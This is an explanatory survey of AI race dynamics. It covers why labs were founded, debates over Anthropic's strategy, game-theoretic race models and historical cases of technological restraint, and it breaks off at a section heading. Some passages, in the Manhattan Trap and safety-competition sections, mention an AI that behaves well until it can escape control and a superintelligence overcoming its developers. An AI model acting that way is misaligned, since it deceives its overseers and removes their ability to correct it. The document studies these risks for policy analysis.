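This has happened several times in the AI industry. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that year. Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI had begun with claims that it would build AI the right way, and that he and his colleagues left because they doubted its leaders' commitment. Musk also fell out with OpenAI and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Some of these founders may well have been right about their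 rivals, but the field has gained at least three companies since the initial worry about Google.

### Drawing others in

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies setting the pace in AI, and calls the race between them the most pivotal in the industry. People worried about how others would build AI helped found both companies.

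Amodei accepts part of this objection. In his November essay he wrote that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, disagrees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), he argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and that it draws other companies into both. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he does not think the second race makes up for the first. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company that is not in the lead can still influence others, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could keep much of the benefit while doing less to speed up the field.

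Much of their disagreement is about how much careful work can reduce the danger. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify his strategy. In the earlier example, if the careful developer's true risk were 28% instead of 10%, a 50% chance of winning would lower the overall risk by only one percentage point, and a slightly more dangerous race would cancel that benefit.

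Amodei's account of hiring and customers is his best answer to the objection that entering the field only makes things worse. Mowshowitz calls the hiring effect "a cool dynamic" and thinks it usually does good. But he worries that candidates might praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, raises the more basic problem that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Companies compete to fix unreliable products because customers complain about them, but a single company that ignores the pressure can cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason to want binding rules as well, and Amodei supports them.

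### Will anyone spend the lead?

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety, which usually means giving up some of the lead. With the earlier numbers, suppose a delay would cut the careful developer's own risk from 10% to 5% and leave the other risks unchanged. The delay would reduce the total risk as long as the developer's chance of winning stayed above 40%. Below that, the greater chance of a reckless rival winning would outweigh the safety gained.

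A leading developer may never think it is time to slow down. If its lead is small, it risks being overtaken, and if its lead is large, slowing down can seem less urgent. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made a similar complaint about the plan Amodei published in September. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to admit outside evaluators, while any actual slowdown depended on other companies and governments. Two months later Anthropic did delay training its next model without waiting for the others, which answers part of the complaint.

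The Mythos models are a clearer example of a company using a lead to make a product safer. Anthropic had them in February 2026 and spent about four months strengthening their safeguards before general release. By October, Constantin reports, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.3 on that one skill therefore lasted no more than about eight months, and Anthropic spent around half of that time on the safeguards.

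The extra time that a lead gives a careful developer is also more useful at some stages than at others. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason to save a lead for the later stages, but the rewards for pressing on are also greatest then.

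The leads companies actually have are much shorter than that. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals speed up by as much, a given gap in capability will last only half as long. A company that slowed down until its lead over China was gone would therefore get at most about a year, and American competitors would overtake it well before then. To get the year or two he wants, Amodei needs either a much larger lead or rivals who agree to slow down too.

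## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

A careful developer who joins a race lowers the total risk only if the race itself adds little danger. Applying the condition *p* × (*r* − *s*) > *d* requires a known value for *d*, the added danger. Economists and philosophers have built models to explain where that danger comes from, how large it can get, and when self-interested competitors would stop adding to it. Other critics of racing argue on strategic grounds that anyone who expects enough from superintelligence to race for it should also expect the race to turn out badly.

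### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms every team.

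Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. That would raise its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε × *s* × *e*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when

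*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With µ at 2, it comes to:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |

In a model of such a race, adding teams makes it more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the consequences of winning. The race is safer when teams differ greatly in skill, because cutting corners on safety then rarely changes who wins. When teams are almost equally skilled, the one that takes the most risk wins, and no team takes any precautions.

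### Why knowing more can make a race worse

In the table, two teams that are bitter enemies take every precaution if neither knows its own capability or the other's. If each learns only its own capability, the formulas give a 33% chance of disaster, because a team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any hope of winning. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 42%.

With full knowledge, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and it will, because even a small chance of success is better than letting a hated rival succeed. To prevent this, the leader must lower its own safety level to 0.3, so that the runner-up could not overtake it even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

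Armstrong and colleagues found that total ignorance was safest in every case. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies today know much more, and Amodei can estimate the leads between them in months.

The model leaves out two things that could make teams more careful. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others, so the teams have no way to enforce a bargain. The model also assumes that no team considers a disaster worse than a hated rival's success, although a disaster might kill everyone.

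### The prize and the shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster AI companies would advance in a race than under a rule that bound them all. Gan models three laboratories during what he calls the takeoff, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI models more capable.

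Two incentives push the laboratories to go faster than would be best for them as a group. First, a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to become the market leader, so each gains by getting ahead, even though one of them would win the market if they all went slowly. Second, each laboratory ignores the risk its speed creates for the others, which is called a hazard externality. A catastrophe at any laboratory would ruin all three, but each considers only its own loss, a third of the total.

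Slowing down helps in this model because it gives safety researchers more time to learn. A year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (roughly the sum of the monthly risks) for laboratories to accept it. The threshold is 0.25 percentage points under a shared rule but 8.3 for a racing laboratory, and competition accounts for 7.5 of those 8.3 points.

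The results are:

| | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
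| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures in the top row are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that the laboratories spend half their computing on capability. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose that split. The other rows show what would change if these assumptions were right. Most of the benefit of the common rule comes from a delay of more than four years, which few governments would accept. A delay of one year still leaves nearly even odds of catastrophe.

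It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest. The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if he removes the hazard externality first. When he assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%, those shares fall to 69% and 20%, respectively.

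A laboratory that cuts its research to the level of the common rule on its own would reduce the risk by only about a quarter as much as the rule would if it bound everyone. Its two rivals would reduce their research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. By Gan's formula, the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

In this model, complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk its research added. This is consistent with the result that knowing about rivals is dangerous, because a laboratory that knows only the size of its rival's lead still has a gap to close. But as Gan points out, real releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what companies publish.

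### Auditing safety without limiting speed

Gan also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which six American companies promised safety controls and audits. The Accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in the model it does not slow the race.

Audits might still persuade laboratories to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5% of its computing to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. This assumes that the laboratories would respond by using all their remaining computing for capability, leaving none to serve customers. If they did not, the risk would be lower. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan does not model how well audits would work, so his result covers only what they could achieve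 by increasing safety research.

His calibration also has limits. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest leads the laboratories to devote the 50% of their computing to capability that he assumes. They can still use more than that. With a nine-month takeoff and the original contest, they devote 95% to capability. When the risk is very low, impatience and the hazard externality push them past 50% even without a contest. Gan also has each laboratory choose one level of research for the whole takeoff, so it cannot slow down when the danger grows or speed up when a rival cheats.

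### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more firms makes a race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that reaches it, but all the firms keep racing.

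Dziuda explained the reason to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 50 from a safe win. If only its two rivals race, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, and the firm's expected loss is 40. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 46%, but it has an 18% chance of a safe win, so its expected loss is 46 minus 9, or 37. It does slightly better by joining, although all three firms would be far better off if nobody raced.

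This may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that binds their rivals relieves the pressure on them. But a limit on computing power is not always the right rule. When there are only a few firms, giving each more resources can reduce the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

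The models differ on whether one firm's restraint spreads. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors argue that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the value of the prize relative to the business each laboratory keeps even if it loses. With three laboratories, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times as much as that business. With five, it must be worth more than fifteen times as much. Below those levels, they speed up. If Gan is right, whether a company can lead by example depends partly on how many rivals it has.

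### When a state would rather stop

Roussel and colleagues consider two states instead of firms, and allow loss of control to be much worse than losing the race. Each state either races, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to take every precaution. They chose the 15% after reading surveys of AI researchers. If the two states are equally capable and there is little doubt about what building superintelligence requires, a state raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while its rival pauses.

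What each state should do depends on how bad it thinks loss of control would be. Call a safe victory worth 1, and suppose the loser gets nothing. For equal rivals, the formulas give:

| Cost of losing control | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

In the middle range, the states face an assurance game, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Raising the loser's payoff from 0 to 0.3 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore make a pause easier to agree on.

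Unequal rivals may respond differently to the same risk. Suppose a front-runner would win 88% of the time if both sides raced or both paused. If the harm from losing control is set at 2, the front-runner prefers to pause even if its rival races. The laggard prefers to race even if the front-runner pauses, because the leader's pause is its best opportunity to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. It is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to use its lead to make time for safety work, because the fear of losing control that slows the leader may not stop the follower.

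In this model, if both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and builds it safely. A permanent moratorium would give both states nothing. With the same 15% risk, a state would then prefer to break the moratorium unless it thought losing control was at least 5.7 times as bad as winning was good. The threshold of 1.6 therefore supports a temporary halt much better than a permanent one.

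Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would make a moratorium easier to reach. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety summits that began in 2023. These are good evidence that people worry about AI, but much weaker evidence that leaders fear AI more than they fear losing to a rival. Trump, for example, still put the race with China first. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

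### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* does not depend on estimates like these. They start from a government's usual reason for racing to superintelligence, which is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage over all others. They argue that if this is true, the race is extremely dangerous for the state that starts it.

The race could cause a war. A rival that believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage will see an approaching American system as a threat to its survival, and it may attack before the system is ready because it could not defend itself afterwards. The winner could also lose control of the system. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power might well overcome its developers' attempts to contain it, and a race leaves them little time to learn how to prevent that. Even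 if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could become powerful enough to ignore courts, legislatures and voters, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from a dictatorship might become a dictatorship itself.

A government that doubts superintelligence would give a decisive advantage has less to fear from the race, but it has also lost its main reason for racing. That is why Katzke and Futerman call the race a trap. Their argument doesn't apply to everyone, though. Some people expect superintelligence to bring great economic benefits without military domination, and they can want to build it quickly for commercial reasons. Others think a rival will build it whatever the United States does, so they can accept every danger on the list and still prefer to arrive first. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the rival is in an assurance game too, and will hold back if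 it can see the United States doing so.

The step from military power to loss of control is the easiest to question. A hydrogen bomb can destroy a city without being likely to escape its builders' control. The step works only if superintelligence would pursue goals of its own because its developers had failed to set them correctly. Many researchers fear this, but a government could expect superintelligence to bring a military advantage without sharing that fear.

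### The triple risk

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar case to international relations scholars. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn of war and loss of control. In place of concentrated power, their third risk is simply that the United States might not win, since a race has at most one winner.

They argue that a race could lead to war even if superintelligence gave no one a decisive advantage. Inspectors can't count AI in the same way as missiles and aircraft, and tests of what it can do are often wrong. Two states might therefore each think they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. One might already have secretly broken into the other's computer networks. Military AI would also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear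 weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate, is a partial precedent.

Some analysts worry that AI could find a country's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving that country unable to retaliate after a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this even if the attacker had superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a state that fears a first strike may attack early, even if its fear is unjustified.

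Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI might also make war less likely. It could help states monitor arms control agreements, and by speeding up economic growth, it could leave them with less to fight over. But these benefits do not depend on anyone racing. They see no sign yet that China is set on racing to superintelligence and want the United States to avoid provoking China into a race.

### If safety helps a developer win

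In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions always slow a team down. A reader in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, suggested that teams might need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. In the model's formula, halving the slowdown from precautions has the same effect as doubling µ. For five teams that are bitter enemies and know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. If precautions didn't slow teams at all, every team would take all of them.

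Competition does encourage some precautions. A company whose AI deletes customers' files will lose customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix the problem. But an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control would sell just as well as a safe one. Competition therefore gives companies little reason to find this fault, the one that people who fear superintelligence worry about most.

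Companies might also use better safety methods to go faster. Gan tried making safety research 25% more productive. If the laboratories had kept the same speed, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63%. But they raised the share of their computing used for capability from 50% to 61%, so the risk fell only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit was lost.

### If the risk is low

Racing does not defeat its purpose when the risk is low enough. A company that expects to cure diseases at a one-in-a-million risk of disaster has no reason to wait for its competitors' consent. In most of the models, low risk leads to racing, but what counts as low in them is not what people would ordinarily call low.

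*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a steady pace. They can match that pace and face no risk, or go faster and accept a chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms always race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. At risk levels in between, they may do either, and a firm cannot bring about the better outcome just by slowing down, because its rival must slow down too.

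In the simplest version, where going too fast always carries the same yearly risk of disaster, that risk is "low" if it is smaller than the extra profit growth both firms get from racing. If their profits grow by 4% a year when both race and 2% when both keep to the safe pace, they will race at any risk below about 2% a year. At 2%, the chance of disaster reaches 50% within 35 years. The firms accept this because they count only their own lost profits and value distant profits less than early ones.

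Many experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe fall in the range where the models predict racing. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were between 5% and 10%, below the 11.8% needed to deter racing in his calibrated model. He thinks the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. If it is not, the laboratories in his model still race, at a level of risk that few people would accept from a power station or an airline.

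### If nobody can see the rival

Rivals can hide their progress, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines what happens when each firm can see the other's progress only after a delay. The firms agree to keep to the safe pace and to race if either breaks the agreement. A firm that cheats can race unnoticed until the delay runs out, and it has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds. A longer delay increases the gain from cheating, and at moderate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes the agreement impossible to sustain. At high levels of risk, the agreement can survive any delay because neither firm wants to outrun safety research, even in secret.

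This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found knowledge of rivals dangerous. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety levels once, so a leader that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its own precautions. The firms in the later model keep adjusting their speed, so they can punish any cheating they detect, and the prospect of punishment deters it. Real AI companies release models every few months and can change course, so the later model is the better guide to an agreement between them. It is less useful for understanding a final sprint, when a company may have no time left to respond.

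*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. If the older model is right about close races, the evaluators should be careful about what they pass on. They could report whether each firm was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing exactly how close the two were. Such monitoring would be hard to arrange between the United States and China because each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. It would also fail against a rival that had never joined the agreement. A state would have to guess at such a rival's progress, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two states guessing about each other can easily end up in a war that both expected to win.

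## The case that restraint is possible

Models of AI races assume that competitors expect to gain something by building. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people overestimate how strongly such gains push technology forward. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies".

### How strong is the push to build?

Many possible machines don't exist because nobody would want them. One of Grace's examples is a machine that spreads caviar on roads. She thinks a sufficiently dangerous AI belongs in the same category. If it would probably destroy whoever switched it on, nobody has an economic incentive to build it, although someone might build it by mistake.

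She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her other examples include genetically modified food, fracking and recombinant DNA, whose early researchers organised a moratorium on some of their own work.

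Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Penicillin was delayed without anyone deciding against it, but the delay suggests that large benefits alone aren't enough to get a technology developed.

Grace also thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a world treaty that every signatory is tempted to break. People also coordinate without treaties. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among those who think they look better, because it would seem odd. Countries with quite different cultures have also become cautious about several of the same technologies. If governments all came to believe that a certain kind of AI would kill them, each would have its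 own reason to avoid it.

Most AI researchers are not that pessimistic. For risks near their median estimate of 5–10%, Grace offers a model in which two developers divide their effort between capability and safety, and half of each one's safety work also protects the other. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival does no safety work. A developer who does the same has an even chance of winning. Working only on safety gives up that chance but is still the better choice, because it takes the rival halfway to full safety.

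In the earlier formula for when a careful developer should enter a race, this lowers *r*, the risk if the rival wins, without the developer having to enter. It works only if the rival uses the research. Grace chose the numbers for illustration and says her models "probably aren't very good", but the models show that a determined rival isn't automatically a reason to race.

### Technologies left on the drawing board

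Maas's survey adds about 160 candidate cases of restraint. His Verfassungsblog essay mentions "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. A Soviet committee ended work on OGAS, an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

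Maas suspects that there are many more cases. People tend to forget weapons that nobody built, and he points out that his survey can include only decisions with a public record. Historians may never hear of a proposal that officials rejected in secret. People may also not realise that a technology missing today could have existed.

The survey can't show how often people choose restraint, because nobody knows how many technologies they could have rejected. Many of its cases also had other causes. French hovertrains, for instance, failed because of conflicts of interest among the country's elite. Maas finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive. He thinks these cases still matter because they show that a technology can fail for reasons other than bad science, and that laws and institutions might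 provide those reasons.

### Three resisted temptations

Under the strict test AI Impacts uses, an actor must have passed up substantial value because of concern about harm to others. The actor need not share that concern, so a company counts even if a regulator stops it over a risk the company doesn't believe in.

The project has investigated three cases in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these rough estimates:

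| Technology | Value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups hold up the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grow into national movements, and politicians react to accidents |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards get blame for mistakes but little credit for successes |

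**Geoengineering** here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the worldwide benefit. But the test is how much a single actor could gain. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with dykes, and an oil company would gain little. The clearest temptation is for a large country, whose net gain might be about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the figure in the table.

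Opposition to geoengineering began with a taboo on publishing. Before 2006 only one or two papers on it appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a leading atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Scientists proposed two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither went ahead. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Governments are unwilling to use an untested technology, so blocking the experiments also prevents its use.

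The restraint has not been complete. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes how the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022, hoping to start cooling the planet. How much countries give up by holding back is also disputed. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* questions even the research, partly on the grounds that climate change has so far had only marginal consequences for human societies. If that is right, countries are giving up less than AI Impacts estimates.

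**Nuclear power** supplies 70% of France's electricity, so the technology clearly works and can appeal to a rich country. In the United States, opponents never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. American utilities have completed only two reactors that they started after 1978, both in Georgia.

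AI Impacts estimates the loss by supposing that better regulation would let nuclear power replace coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power were then $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, the country would save $16 billion a year. Air pollution from coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, so the switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Both figures are above the ranges in the table.

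Germany closed nuclear plants that were already running, a decision its government made in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, did $1.8 billion of climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefits, from avoided waste and accident risk, were $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011.

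German and Italian voters feared accidents in their own countries, so they were partly protecting themselves. Their decisions count as restraint in the broader sense used here, but they fit AI Impacts' strict test poorly.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, they wait for people to catch it naturally. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have produced Covid-19 vaccines two months sooner. A campaign group found 38,000 people willing to take part, but the first trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

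AI Impacts spreads the pandemic's cost to the United States evenly over 25 months and concludes that avoiding two of those months would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. A second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccination began, gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved.

Both figures depend on researchers being ready by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. But AI Impacts also reports that preparing a challenge trial usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, and that the minimum is eight. If researchers had started preparing in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, and had taken eight months, they would have been ready in September. A two-month trial would then have ended in November, at about the same time as the ordinary ones. The benefit therefore depends on preparing much faster than usual, or on having started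 before the pandemic.

The explanation for the delay is more convincing than the estimate of the harm it caused. Congress set up the American system of ethics boards in 1974 after several scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated. A board risks disgrace if it approves a harmful trial, but it rarely hears from the patients a blocked trial would have saved. Researchers have no right of appeal. Boards have still approved challenge trials of dozens of vaccines and treatments, so they have slowed this technology without stopping it.

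### What stops a technology

Rick Korzekwa's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts, 2023) draws general lessons from the three cases, one of which is to separate decisions about safety from the rewards of going ahead. An ethics board doesn't share in a drug company's profits, so it can refuse something worth billions. A careful AI developer that judges its own safety has no such separation, and Korzekwa suggests looking at similar boards for AI.

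Professional norms make such rules much stronger. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined, and it might also lose its standing in medicine and be unable to continue. Scientists have particular influence while a technology is young, since funders and politicians tend to follow what they take to be the scientific consensus. But one respected person can easily break a taboo, as Crutzen did with his paper.

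Past harms also play a part in opposition to a technology. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials still cite Tuskegee, although Korzekwa can't tell how much such events cause opposition and how much they give existing opponents a good example.

Limits on using a technology can also slow its development. At first, nuclear plants became cheaper by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, as builders learned from experience. From about 1970, regulation and protests led to fewer plants being built, so builders learned less and the technology stayed expensive. Korzekwa is unsure whether limiting use would slow AI development, because companies might be able to develop dangerous systems without deploying them widely.

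In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg compares successful bans with failures. Governments agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. But the United States failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, because people could easily copy the code and send it abroad. Sandberg concludes that bans work best when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

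Together, these cases suggest six conditions that favour restraint:

| Condition | How it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Fewer parties have to agree | Large nuclear weapons |
| Visible work | Others can detect a violation | Building a reactor |
| Weak demand | People give up little | Human cloning |
| Available substitutes | People can get a similar benefit another way | Dykes in place of geoengineering |
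| Professional norms | Violators lose funding and standing | Geoengineering papers before 2006 |
| Law | Going ahead becomes costly even for those who disagree | American reactor rules |

Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well, because few organisations can afford to build the most capable models. It does worse on the others. Korzekwa notes that a reactor is recognisable early in its construction, while a data centre training a dangerous AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Many researchers have built careers in AI, so a taboo would be harder to establish than it was for geoengineering. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses until it was finished. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model on the way to a more powerful one.

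### Did anyone give up much?

A sceptic could object that many of these technologies would not have been profitable. Korzekwa considers this the biggest doubt about the three cases, because it is unclear who would have received the money. A power company, for example, can't charge people for the cleaner air they breathe. Korzekwa even questions whether a vaccine maker would have earned more by finishing two months earlier, although AI Impacts' case study estimates billions of dollars in extra profit.

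American nuclear power has the same problem. AI Impacts' $16 billion figure comes from replacing coal with nuclear power, but natural gas has become so cheap that replacing it would save little money even under better rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the industry's repeated disappointments to construction delays and cost overruns, as well as problems with safety, waste and environmental damage. Estimates of reactor costs also have a poor record. The Cato Institute describes how promises of plants at $1,500–2,000 per kilowatt, far below actual costs at the time, persuaded the American and British governments to launch large programmes.

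Weather weapons may be another example of restraint. Maas credits treaties with ending their use, but Sandberg points out that cloud seeding in Vietnam was limited and unreliable, so armies had little to lose by giving it up.

This objection doesn't explain Germany, which had already paid to build its reactors and then spent more to replace their output. Restraint can also be part of what makes a technology unprofitable. American reactors became unprofitable partly because regulators, under public pressure, made them so expensive. If a government made dangerous AI unprofitable in the same way, the companies that dropped it would be making an ordinary business decision, but the government would still have restrained the technology.

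### When restraint does harm

Some of this caution probably led to more deaths than it prevented. IFP, an American policy institute, cites a review of challenge trials from 1980 to 2023 that found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants. Korzekwa calls public support for America's nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken", and Grace says much of the caution in her examples was probably excessive.

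These mistakes show that public opposition is a poor guide to which technologies people should stop, though they don't weaken the claim that people can stop one. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power, but its victims die gradually and with little publicity, while a reactor accident dominates the news. A movement against AI could likewise block a useful medical system and overlook a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

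Supporters of restraint can answer that the two kinds of mistake differ in scale. Delaying a good technology can lead to many deaths, but later generations still get it, whereas there would be no later generations if an AI system caused human extinction. This supports a high standard of caution for the few technologies that could plausibly do such harm, but not for every vaccine trial.

### Delay and permanence

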